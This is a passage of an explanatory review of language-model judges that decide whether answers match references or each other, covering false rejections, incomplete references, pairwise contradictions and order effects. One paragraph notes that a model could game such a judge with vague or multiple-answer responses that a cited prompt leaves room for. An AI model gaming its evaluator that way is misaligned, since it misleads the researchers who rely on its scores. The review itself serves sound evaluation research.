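| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as judge, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
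| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

The small Qwen3 model did better with the reference answer than DeepSeek-V3 did without it, even though DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many. Having the reference answer lets a judge simply compare two expressions instead of almost having to solve the problem.

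The table also shows why a plausible accuracy isn't enough. Judging each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from a judge that saw the reference answer. But the method's pi was 0.43, which means it was often right and wrong about different questions.

Mathematical answers are easy to judge, and a program can mark them anyway, so the researchers turned to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options. Many questions make no sense without them ("Which of the following is correct?"). For MMLU-Pro, they had DeepSeek-V3 rate how answerable each question was on its own, kept 5,500 of the 12,000 questions, and drew a sample of 800, balanced by subject. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 of these. All four models answered every GPQA-Diamond question, which gave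 792 responses.

Two authors independently graded each dataset. They compared every response with the reference answer, using web search and calculators, and spent about a minute per question on MMLU-Pro and five minutes on GPQA-Diamond, where each question came with four responses. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the options and whether it had only one right answer. The analysis included only the questions that both graders rated highly on both criteria, which were 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

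On these questions, judges with the reference again did far better than the alternatives, including judges without one. The small Qwen3 models agreed with the two people almost as closely as the people agreed with each other, and the larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human agreement. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false acceptances, so they overestimated accuracy. Replacing one reference-based judge with another changed few model rankings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers also saw no sign that judges favoured their own answers.

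They acknowledge several limits. Some questions need expertise that the graders lacked, and the graders disagreed about some answers even after filtering. The filters removed many of the questions on law, psychology and history, leaving a set weighted towards science and engineering. The results don't cover tasks such as translation, summarisation and coding, or questions with several right answers unless the dataset lists them all. Comparing an answer with a reference can also be harder than checking the answer directly. For example, if a question asks for any graph containing a cycle, it is easy to test the answer for a cycle but hard to decide whether it has the same structure as the reference graph.

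Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could game the judge, for example by giving vague answers or listing several. Their prompt leaves some room for this, because it lets a response include "additional possible correct answers" but also tells the judge not to assess correctness. A judge that follows the second instruction cannot check whether an additional answer is correct, such as whether Susan belongs on a list of Obama's children.

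### Correct answers that the judge rejects

The filter to questions with one right answer removes the cases in which a reference list is most likely to be incomplete. Feng and colleagues kept such cases because they needed to know whether answers were factually correct, regardless of what the dataset listed. They were studying how marking errors affect the choice between methods of estimating a model's confidence.

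A judge was given the reference list and labeled each of the 624 answers used for development as correct or incorrect. It rejected 66 correct answers (strict errors) and accepted 5 wrong ones (lenient errors). Most of the strict errors occurred where the references were incomplete.

They then drew 998 new answers from EVOUNA, a collection of five systems' answers to two sets of trivia and search questions. Annotators labelled 400 of them, seeing only the question and the answer and looking up the facts themselves. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are wrong. The two-label judge rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Half the sample was marked incorrect in EVOUNA, probably a larger share than a good system would produce, so 20% may overstate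 false rejection in ordinary use, but the judge is clearly more likely to reject a correct answer than to accept a wrong one.

Legal answers show the same lopsidedness. Chae and colleagues built a Korean dataset of 876 real enquiries about fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. GPT-4o answered questions and also judged its own answers, and the researchers compared its verdicts with human ones:

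| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

These are shares of all answers. People accepted 61.2 + 10.8 = 72.0%, and the judge rejected 10.8/72.0 = 15% of those. It accepted 0.9/28.0 = 3% of the answers that people rejected. In the first section's notation, s is 0.85 and c is 0.97. The model was stricter than the human raters here, even though it was judging its own answers.

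Many of the false rejections occurred when the official reply was short, because the judge treated it as complete and penalised answers that gave more specific detail. In other cases the judge rejected accurate answers for giving too little detail, although people accepted them. The rare false acceptances included generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the human raters also had the relevant legal documents, while the judge's prompt contained only the question, the official reply and the answer.

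Riddles are even harder to mark against a reference answer, since a good riddle can have a solution that its writer didn't think of. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from native speakers in 62 communities and had native speakers mark models' answers. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so this means 9 November, and the reference answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"), a name for that date. The marker accepted "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" as a different valid answer and rejected "9. November" because it is the date, not its name.

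Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rejected about 5% of the answers that people had labelled simply correct and 25% to 29% of those labelled valid but different from the reference. They shared about two thirds of their errors, so accepting a verdict only when both agree, as Nguyen and colleagues do, still accepts many wrong verdicts.

The judges were also lenient towards the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. A strong model's wrong answers are probably closer to the truth and harder to catch, but some of the apparent leniency may come from human error. If people wrongly reject 2% of correct answers, those mistakes make up 7% of the rejected answers for a model that is right 80% of the time (1.6 of every 21.6), but only 0.2% for a model that is right 10% of the time (0.2 of every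 90.2). A perfect judge would accept these wrongly rejected answers, and so would seem lenient only towards the strong model.

### Whose error is it?

Three of Feng and colleagues' examples separate the causes. In each, annotators judged the prediction correct and the two-label judge rejected it:

| Question | Prediction | Reference answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the largest city in Ohio? | Columbus | Cleveland | reference out of date |
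| Where in Australia does Dame Edna Everage come from? | Melbourne | Moonee Ponds | reference narrower than the question requires |
| Which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps"? | New Zealand Cricket | New Zealand national cricket team | judge too literal |

Columbus and Cleveland are different cities, so the judge was right to answer "different". The reference is wrong, and a better judge would give the same verdict. Moonee Ponds is a suburb of Melbourne, and whether the judge should accept "Melbourne" depends on the standard. It shouldn't if the answer must give at least as much information as the reference. Only the Black Caps verdict is clearly the judge's error.

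Reference lists have other faults. Feng and colleagues checked the lists behind 52 of their questions, found 11 partly wrong and could not decide about 3 more. One question asked for a river's source and its end, and the reference gave only the end.

A judge can reject a correct prediction because it misjudges the match or because the reference list is incomplete, and sensitivity measured against the references counts only the first kind of error. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 predictions are factually correct, and that the reference list covers 60 of those. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 and rejects the other 3, along with the 10 that the list leaves out. Its sensitivity is 57/60 = 0.95 measured against the references, but 57/70 = 0.81 measured against the facts. Ten of the 13 false rejections come from the list, and changing the judge's prompt will not remove them as long as the judge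 follows the references.

Giving judges more information does help. Feng and colleagues' development answers included 26 that are labeled incorrect in EVOUNA but that annotators judged correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while those also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

FactForm builds on this. It accepts any prediction that matches a reference, unless the prediction also states something false about what the question asks. If nothing matches, it uses a short note drawn from Wikipedia. A separate step writes the note from the question alone, so the prediction can't influence the evidence. On the new EVOUNA answers, FactForm's average shortfall on correct answers was 0.082, against 0.198 for the two-label judge. But it was more lenient with wrong answers, which scored 0.073 on average against 0.027,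 and it cost about four times as much. Some of the leniency comes from loosely worded notes. One note described a gale as covering forces 8 and 9 on the Beaufort scale, and FactForm accepted "9" when the right answer was 8.

The extra step doesn't always reduce error. On an earlier set of answers, the two-label judge had a lower average error than FactForm, 0.046 against 0.069. Feng and colleagues conclude that matching is hard to improve on when the references are complete and current.

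### Why other studies find near-perfect agreement

Several studies report that their judges agreed with people almost completely. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which compares sources of uncertainty in models' answers, reports agreement of 98.0% on questions with one answer, 99.3% on questions with several and 100% on ambiguous ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that each judge agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Kappa was 0.79 to 0.81 between judges and markers, and 0.80 between markers.

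Much of the difference comes from what the human markers had in front of them:

| Study | Questions | What people judged by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | one right answer, after filtering | the reference answer | about as good as a second person |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | factual, with a separate prompt for each type | the judge's own guidelines | 98% to 100% agreement |
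| Nguyen and colleagues | riddles | the reference answer and local knowledge | 5% of plainly correct answers rejected, 25% to 29% of valid alternatives |
| Chae and colleagues | fire-safety law | the official reply and the legal documents | 15% of correct answers rejected |
| Feng and colleagues | trivia and search questions | facts they looked up | about 20% of correct answers rejected |

People who grade by the reference answer will reject "Columbus" just as the judge does, and the study will count that as agreement. Such a study measures the judge's errors but not errors in the reference. People who look up the facts will find both kinds of error. So the high and low agreement figures can all be accurate.

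The difficulty of judging also depends on the type of question. A question that asks for one name or number is unlikely to have a correct answer missing from the reference, and *Why Don't You Know?* handles questions with several answers by giving the judge the whole set. For ambiguous questions, its prompt has the judge decide whether the response gives a concrete answer, which is easier than deciding whether two answers mean the same. An official reply on fire-safety law is several sentences long, and people can disagree about how much of it an answer must repeat.

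Judging answers also depends on local knowledge. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, agreement between judges and people ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from answers that are hard for anyone to mark. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two human markers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed.

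Small samples can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. With agreement in 50 cases out of 50, the true disagreement rate could still be about 6%. If the errors occur mostly on unusual but valid answers, a random sample of 50 may contain hardly any such answers. Nguyen and colleagues could detect the problem because their markers gave valid alternatives a separate label. To find out how much of the error comes from the references, a researcher can have people mark the same answers twice, once against the reference list and once against the facts.

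## Judging two predictions against each other

A reference answer is usually short. It gives the judge the correct fact and shows roughly how much detail the question calls for. When a judge compares two predictions, neither shows the level of detail needed, and both may be long, vague or wrong.

Suppose two models answer the question "When did people first land on the Moon?" with "in the late 1960s" and "July 1969". If the reference answer is "1969", the judge can reject the first as too vague and accept the second. Without the reference, the judge could reasonably call the answers the same because both can be true, or different because only one gives a year.

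Wrong answers cause another difficulty. Suppose the question is who first walked on the Moon, and the predictions are "Buzz Aldrin" and "the pilot of Apollo 11's lunar module". A judge comparing each prediction with the reference answer, "Neil Armstrong", can correctly reject both without identifying them as the same man. It has to make that identification when comparing the predictions with each other, and two wrong predictions are the main case where that comparison is needed.

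Judging 20 predictions against each other also takes 190 verdicts, while judging them against a reference takes only 20. If 3% of verdicts are wrong, each question has an average of 5.7 wrong pair verdicts, compared with 0.6 wrong reference verdicts. If errors were independent, all 190 pair verdicts would be right on 0.3% of questions, and all 20 reference verdicts on 54%. Wrong pair verdicts can also contradict the other pair verdicts.

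One remedy is to specify in the prompt how much detail must match. *MemBubble* (2026), which measures how an AI agent's memory affects the variety of its answers, tells its judge to treat answers with the same core as equivalent even if they differ in detail or added caveats. Under this rule, "July 1969" matches "20 July 1969". But the same prompt defines two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, and someone who has read "July 1969" might well benefit from learning the day. The judge has to decide which instruction takes priority.

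### A comparison step and a summary step

Some researchers ask one model the same question many times and treat disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, split all such measures into two steps:

1. Comparison: an operator s scores how far answers i and j to a question agree, which fills a table S with Sᵢⱼ = s(i, j).
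2. Summary: a function F turns the whole table into one uncertainty score, U = F(S).

If the answers are "George Orwell", "Eric Arthur Blair" and "Aldous Huxley", and F computes U as the share of pairs that differ, a correct comparison matches the first two answers. Two of the three pairs then differ, so U is 0.67. If the comparison doesn't recognize "George Orwell" as Blair's pen name, all three pairs count as different and U is 1. A more sophisticated F can't correct this error, because it uses only the table, not the text of the answers.

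Measuring the disagreement rate between two models also takes two steps. A judge first compares each pair of answers, and a count of the disagreements then summarizes the verdicts. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have put most of their effort into the summary and have used models built for other purposes to make the comparison.

### Four tests of borrowed comparison tools

They tested three such tools. The first is a sentence encoder, which scores two answers by the cosine similarity of their vectors. The second takes the vectors from inside a language model, at the last token of each answer. The third is an entailment model, used here to give a probability instead of a yes or no.

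| Tool | Pairs of answers | Correct relation | Mean score | Hoche and colleagues' own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder | a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | different | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Internal representations | a right and a wrong answer with the same last four words | different | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Entailment model | the shortest and longest correct answers | same | 0.29 | 0.80 |
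| Entailment model | a full sentence and the bare reference answer | same | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The plan was 1,000 pairs per test, but the test of internal representations has only 491, because few pairs of sampled answers with one right and one wrong end in the same four words.

In the sentence-encoder test, a language model rewrote correct answers with one fact changed, for example by naming Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*. The score of 0.91 shows that contradictory answers can score high because they share a topic and wording. The same encoder averaged only 0.36 on the equivalent pairs in the bottom row, so a cut-off low enough to accept a typical pair there would also accept a typical contradiction.

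The internal representations failed because the vector is taken at the end of each answer and mostly reflects the answer's ending. "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film" differ only at the start, so their vectors are similar.

The entailment score of 0.29 is low partly because mutual entailment counts extra detail as a difference. One answer is "Charles Darwin" and the other adds that Darwin published the book in 1859. But the score averages both directions, and a model that always judged that the long answer entails the short one would score at least 0.5, so this model must often get that direction wrong.

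The standard doesn't explain the low score in the last test, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other when read with the question. Hoche and colleagues attribute the score to training, since entailment models were trained on complete sentences written by people and many reference answers are fragments.

Unlike a prompted language-model judge, these tools get no instruction about what counts as the same, and they return a score instead of a verdict. The four tests are a good reason to distrust studies that use these tools to compare predictions, but they don't measure the sensitivity or specificity of an equivalence judge.

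### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to replace the entailment model. It takes the question and one answer and produces a vector, and the similarity of two answers is the inner product of their vectors. Twenty answers therefore require 20 passes through the encoder, and the comparison step takes 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the entailment model.

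The training needed no human labels for pairs. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times, and a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-32B, gave a reference verdict on every answer. Two correct answers to a question then served as a "same" pair, and a correct and an incorrect answer as a "different" pair. The 1,720 questions with at least two correct answers and one incorrect answer could supply both. For a correct answer a, another correct answer p and a wrong answer w, training reduces the loss

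max(0, sim(a, w) − sim(a, p) + 0.2).

The loss is zero when the two correct answers are more similar than the mixed pair by at least 0.2. For example, if the mixed pair has a similarity of 0.6, a correct pair with a similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of zero, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.1.

The researchers used the encoder in existing uncertainty measures and computed the AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best version averaged 0.76 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The new encoder improved the result in 120 of 126 comparisons.

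This is good evidence that the comparison step had been limiting these measures. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.68 before the change and from 0.72 to 0.76 after it, so the choice of comparison mattered more than the choice of summary. Still, AUROC measures how well agreement among answers predicts correctness, which is only indirect evidence that the individual comparisons are right. The study also didn't test a prompted judge in the comparison step, so it's unclear whether the encoder would beat one.

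The encoder's average scores in the table are close to 0.5, the cut-off for putting two answers in the same group. They are 0.45 for answers with a changed fact and 0.57 for a sentence compared with a bare answer, so many individual pairs probably fall on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Training results depended heavily on the choice of "different" pairs. The mean AUROC was 0.76 with wrong answers to the same question, but 0.71 with answers to other questions, which an encoder can tell apart by topic alone. The untrained encoder scored 0.68. The choice presumably matters for testing a judge too, because obviously different pairs show little about how it handles near misses.

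The method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) gives the counterexample "Name one Spanish-speaking country". "Mexico" and "Peru" are both correct, but training the encoder on them as a "same" pair would teach it to treat different answers as equivalent. The assumption also affects the test of short and long answers, since two correct answers to such a question may deserve a low score.

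Errors in the reference verdicts cause the opposite problem. If the judge rejects a correct answer because the reference list is incomplete, that answer can be labeled "different" from one that means the same.

The encoder is never trained on pairs of wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues reply that it learns equivalence, not truth, and they report a similarity of 0.98 between "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France". That is encouraging, but it is one example, and both sentences use exactly the same words. A harder test would compare two wrong answers that are worded differently, like the two descriptions of Aldrin.

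### How prompted judges do on pairs and lists

The most favourable results come from Jain and colleagues, who tested whether judges could tell when two responses to a prompt differ in a way that matters for the task. They told the judges to look for a different correct answer if the question has several, or a different plot or setting if the task is a story. Eleven people labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different" without this guidance. The judges' verdicts correlated with the majority label at 0.90 to 0.94.

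All three judges matched the human majority on every pair for questions with one right answer and for those with several. But there were only 15 pairs of each type, and a judge with a true error rate of nearly 10% could match the majority on all 30 by luck. On creative writing, the correlations were between 0.67 and 0.87, and people agreed less with each other.

The instructions probably explain much of this success. *NoveltyBench* (2025) takes a more general approach, training a small classifier on 1,000 hand-labelled pairs to predict whether two outputs are equivalent for a user. When Jain and colleagues ran that classifier on their own pairs, its correlation with the majority was 0.60 overall and 0.13 on questions with several right answers. The classifier had no description of the task's particular standard, but it is also much smaller than the judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate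 the effect of the instructions.

Results look worse when a study scores whole lists of answers. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model the same question about an image five times and picked one of the five replies at random. A judge then counted how many of the five meant the same as that reply, giving a score from 1 to 5. Two experts also scored 100 of these lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge's score matched theirs exactly on 66% of lists and was within one point on 91%.

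A judge that is right on most individual comparisons can still reach exact agreement of only 66%, because each score depends on four comparisons. If a judge made these independently and got each one right 90% of the time, it would get all four right on 0.9⁴ = 66% of lists. This is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and two opposite errors can cancel. The larger errors are more worrying. The mean absolute error was 0.49 points, or 49 points over 100 lists. The 25 lists that were off by one account for 25 of those points, so the other 9 lists with errors were off by an average of 2.7. On a five-point scale, an error that large can make near-unanimous replies look scattered.

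Longer texts are harder to compare. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) compared comments by teachers and language models on pupils' mathematical reasoning and on essays. The comments averaged about 140 words, and none served as a reference. The researchers doubted that even experts could reliably score the similarity of two comments, so they showed experts three at a time and asked which was the most different.

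GPT-4.1 did better on this task than word overlap, sentence encoders or topic models, but much worse than the experts. For the comments on mathematics, it picked the experts' majority choice in 71% of the sets that experts found easy and 44% of those they found hard, where guessing would give 33%. It did worse when asked to score pairs directly than when asked to pick the odd one out.

An odd-one-out task doesn't require the judge to decide whether two comments are similar enough to count as the same. But the judge must pick exactly one of the three comments even when all three are identical or all three are unrelated, so the choices can't give a disagreement rate without a separate rule for making that decision.

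A judge can also be less reliable than any of the people it replaces. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model gives the same reasons in different languages. Bilingual annotators compared 60 pairs of English and Chinese reasoning traces, the step-by-step explanations that a model writes before its answer. Both traces in each pair reached the same correct answer. The annotators labelled each pair "same", "partially different" or "substantially different", and GPT-5.6 judged the pairs using the same instructions.

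The judge's agreement with the human consensus was 0.576, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.633. Adding the judge as a fifth annotator cut Krippendorff's alpha from 0.46 to 0.24. The judge never used the label "substantially different". In one pair, the first trace eliminated every option in turn and the second went straight to the answer. The annotators unanimously labeled the two traces substantially different, but the judge labeled them the same.

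Sun and colleagues also report that the judge was within one label of the human majority 95.6% of the time. On a three-point scale this is weak evidence of skill, because a judge that always answered "partially different" would score 100%. Exact agreement was only 42%. The annotators also found it hard to compare the reasoning traces, which are much longer than most answers, so these figures shouldn't be read as an error rate for judging whether two names or dates match.

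### Does accuracy on reference verdicts carry over?

Judges given a reference answer usually score higher in validation studies. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) used a DeepSeek model to mark free-text answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. One of the researchers reviewed 127 answers, set aside 3 as too ambiguous to label, and agreed with the judge on 120 of the other 124. The judge also labelled 195 of 200 constructed examples correctly. Half of these were equivalent to the reference, so a judge that rejected most answers couldn't have done so well. *Why Don't You Know?* found similar agreement, between 98% and 100%.

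A judge can still be highly accurate on long or technical text if it has something fixed to compare the text with. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, Xie and Wang (2026) removed steps from formal proofs that programs work correctly and had models fill the gaps. They tested eight judges on whether the completions were semantically correct, and the best, GPT-5 mini, agreed with the authors' consensus 92.7% of the time.

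The studies use different judges, tasks and measures of agreement, and none has the same judge give both kinds of verdict on the same questions, so the gap between the lower and higher figures doesn't show how much worse judges do without a reference. The perfect scores in Jain and colleagues' small sample of factual questions suggest that pair verdicts can be accurate when the answers are simple and the prompt states what counts as a difference. Many of the problems in other studies may come from long texts and loose standards, which would make reference verdicts harder too.

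The case of two wrong answers to a factual question matters most for comparing models, but it is also the least tested. Sun and colleagues used only traces with correct answers, and the teachers' comments in Nam and colleagues' study had no single right answer. Jain and colleagues break their results down by type of task, and Nguyen, Li and colleagues report one set of figures for all lists, so neither study shows how judges do when both answers are wrong.

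A judge may err in one direction when comparing answers with references and in the other when comparing two predictions. With incomplete references, judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, but on reasoning traces GPT-5.6 overlooked differences that people thought substantial. A researcher who assumes that a judge is as strict on pairs as it was against references could therefore adjust the disagreement rate in the wrong direction.

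## Why separate verdicts contradict one another

Three answers and the verdicts on their three pairs form a triad. As the Orwell example showed, those verdicts can be impossible to reconcile.

### Eight patterns, five groupings

Each pair gets "same" or "different", which allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns. R is the reference answer, and A and B are the two predictions:

| A against R | B against R | A against B | Grouping that fits |
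|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | all three together |
| same | different | different | A with R, B alone |
| different | same | different | B with R, A alone |
| different | different | same | A with B, R alone |
| different | different | different | each alone |
| same | same | different | none |
| same | different | same | none |
| different | same | same | none |

Three answers can be divided into groups in only five ways, and each way produces one pattern of verdicts. The remaining three patterns each have two "same" verdicts and one "different", so they fit no grouping. A triad with one of these patterns is a contradictory triad.

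People who match database records have the same problem, because they also decide pair by pair which records describe the same person or product. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) uses transitivity and a second rule: if A = B and B ≠ C, then A ≠ C. Either rule, applied to every ordering of the three answers, excludes exactly the three patterns at the bottom of the table.

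Longer lists of answers leave much more room for contradiction. Four answers have 6 pairs, which allow 64 patterns of verdicts, but only 15 of those patterns sort the answers into consistent groups. With five answers, only 52 of 1,024 patterns do.

### Reading the contradictory patterns

If the judge marks answers A and B as each matching the reference answer R but not each other, it has counted both models as right and as giving different answers. This isn't always a mistake, so two things need checking before calling it one.

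When a judge says that two answers each match the reference R but differ from each other, its verdicts reveal a mistake only if R is a single answer and all three verdicts use the same transitive standard. If the reference list contains several right answers, as for the snake in *The Jungle Book*, two models can both be right and still differ. Under a one-directional standard, which accepts answers more specific than the reference, "Labrador" and "poodle" both match "dog", and a judge that then calls them different has made no error. The Orwell example meets both conditions, so at least one of its verdicts is wrong.

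In the other two patterns, the judge marks one model's answer right and the other's wrong, yet rules that the two answers mean the same. Suppose the reference answer is "George Orwell". The judge accepts "Eric Arthur Blair" and rejects "E. A. Blair", but then rules that these two names mean the same. Such verdicts are contradictory even when a question has several reference answers, because if A matches one of them and B means the same as A, then B matches it too.

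### How often independent errors cause contradictions

Suppose the judge has sensitivity s and specificity c on every pair, and its errors on different pairs are independent. A triad is contradictory when exactly two of its three verdicts are "same", and the probability of this depends on which of the three answers actually mean the same.

If all three answers are the same, the judge must get two pairs right and one wrong. The chance of this for a particular pair being the wrong one is s × s × (1 − s), and any of the three pairs can be the wrong one:

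3s²(1 − s).

If two answers are the same and one is different, there is one matching pair and two non-matching pairs. The judge can accept the matching pair and wrongly accept one of the other two, which has a chance of 2s(1 − c)c. Or it can wrongly reject the matching pair and wrongly accept both others. Together:

2s(1 − c)c + (1 − s)(1 − c)².

If all three answers are different, the judge must wrongly accept two pairs and correctly reject the third:

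3(1 − c)²c.

Here are the results for several judges. The values in the second row come from the 200 invented pairs in the first section, and those in the third from the judge of fire-safety answers that Chae and colleagues tested:

| s | c | All the same | Two the same | All different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 13.5% | 9.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 24.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 32.5% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
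| 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

When all three answers in a triad agree, a judge that is right 95% of the time contradicts itself on more than one triad in eight. Contradictions should therefore be most common on easy questions that both models get right, provided the judge is no more accurate on those. Suppose that, of 100 questions, all three answers agree on 60, two agree on 30 and none agree on 10. If the judge is 95% accurate on both matching and differing pairs, the expected number of contradictory triads is 10.9, with 8.1 from the first group, 2.7 from the second and 0.1 from the third.

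Contradictions are hard to avoid when each question has many answers. Yu and colleagues draw 16 answers per question, which form 120 pairs and 560 triads. If all 16 mean the same and s is 0.99, the judge gets every pair right on only 30% of such questions. A single false rejection creates 14 contradictory triads, because each of the other 14 answers still matches both members of the rejected pair.

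### What contradictions reveal about errors

Under a transitive standard, correct verdicts always sort answers into consistent groups, so every contradictory triad contains at least one error. A tolerance rule gives no such guarantee. Contradictions are a useful warning because finding them takes no human labels. *TransClean* (2025) uses them to find false matches among database records. If a model matches record 1 with record 2 and record 2 with record 3, but rejects the match between 1 and 3, the three verdicts need checking.

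The contradiction alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong. If the judge matches predictions A and B to R but not to each other, it may have wrongly rejected the match between A and B, or wrongly accepted the match between one of them and R.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that accepts every pair or rejects every pair never contradicts itself. More realistically, a judge might fail to connect Eric Arthur Blair with George Orwell. If the reference is "George Orwell" and two models answer "Eric Arthur Blair" and "E. A. Blair", the judge rejects both answers but matches them with each other. These three verdicts are consistent, but the two rejections are wrong, and both models lose credit for a right answer.

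Whether a single error shows up depends on where it falls:

| True relation | The single error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all the same | rejects one pair | contradictory |
| two the same | accepts a non-matching pair | contradictory |
| two the same | rejects the matching pair | fits "each alone" |
| all different | accepts one pair | fits "two together" |

With s = c = 0.95, 14.3% of triads contain at least one wrong verdict, whatever the true relation among the answers. A contradiction appears in 95% of these faulty triads when all three answers are the same, 63% when two are the same, and only 5% when all are different. Checking for contradictions is therefore a good way to find false rejections among right answers but a poor way to find false acceptances among unrelated wrong ones.

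### Random variation between calls

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so the same judge may match "Eric Arthur Blair" with "Orwell" in one call and reject the pair in the next. If it has also matched both names with "George Orwell", the rejection contradicts those two matches.

Researchers can reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, but some variation remains. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran judges five times on identical input at a temperature close to zero, and the judgements were identical 89.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.89 at that temperature and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Most judge types in the study gave scores from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, so a judge with only two possible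 verdicts would probably vary less.

Repeated verdicts vary much more on some tasks than on others. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times each which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge 8 of the 29 tasks had rates above 20%, and one task reached 56%. Yagubyan had picked responses of similar quality to make the test demanding. The order of the responses also changed at random between calls, so the 13.6% combines random variation with the effect of order.

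### The order of the two answers

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first, although order does not affect whether two answers mean the same. For example, a judge might in practice check whether the second answer gives at least as much information as the first. Suppose the question is when people first landed on the Moon, R is "July 1969", A is "20 July 1969" and B is "in July of 1969". When R comes first, the judge returns "same" for both A and B. If it then reads A before B, it returns "different" because B leaves out the day, and the triad is contradictory. If it reads B before A, it returns "same" and there is no contradiction.

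The direct evidence that the order of two sentences affects verdicts of sameness comes from older, smaller models. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. Swapping the sentences reversed its label on more than 3% of pairs. A simple model that ignores word order never changed its label. *Striking a Balance* (2022) attributes such reversals partly to how these models encode the position of each word, and adds a training penalty for inconsistency.

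The figures for prompted judges are much larger, and they come from preference judging, where swapping the responses should reverse the verdict and leave a tie unchanged. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, found that eight judges broke this rule in 31.4% of cases on average, and that even the best did so in 24.4%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found rates over 1,120 pairs of answers ranging from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

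Some of those reversals would have happened without a swap. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) estimates how many for judges of edited images by also repeating each comparison in its original order. One judge, Qwen3.5, reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 10.5% when it stayed the same, so the change in order caused most of the reversals after a swap.

Judging every pair in both orders reveals contradictory verdicts but doesn't resolve them. Preference studies often record a tie when the two verdicts conflict, but an equivalence judge has no neutral verdict. Counting conflicts as "different" lowers sensitivity, and counting them as "same" lowers specificity.

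### Standards that shift with the pair

A judge may apply a stricter standard to one pair of answers than to another because of how the answers in each pair look side by side. For example, three answers to "How high is Mount Everest?" might be "8,849 m", "8,800 m" and "8,848 m". The judge may treat 8,800 as rounded and match it with both of the others, but reject 8,849 against 8,848 because both look exact and they differ. The rejected pair is the closest of the three pairs, so no fixed margin of error could produce these verdicts.

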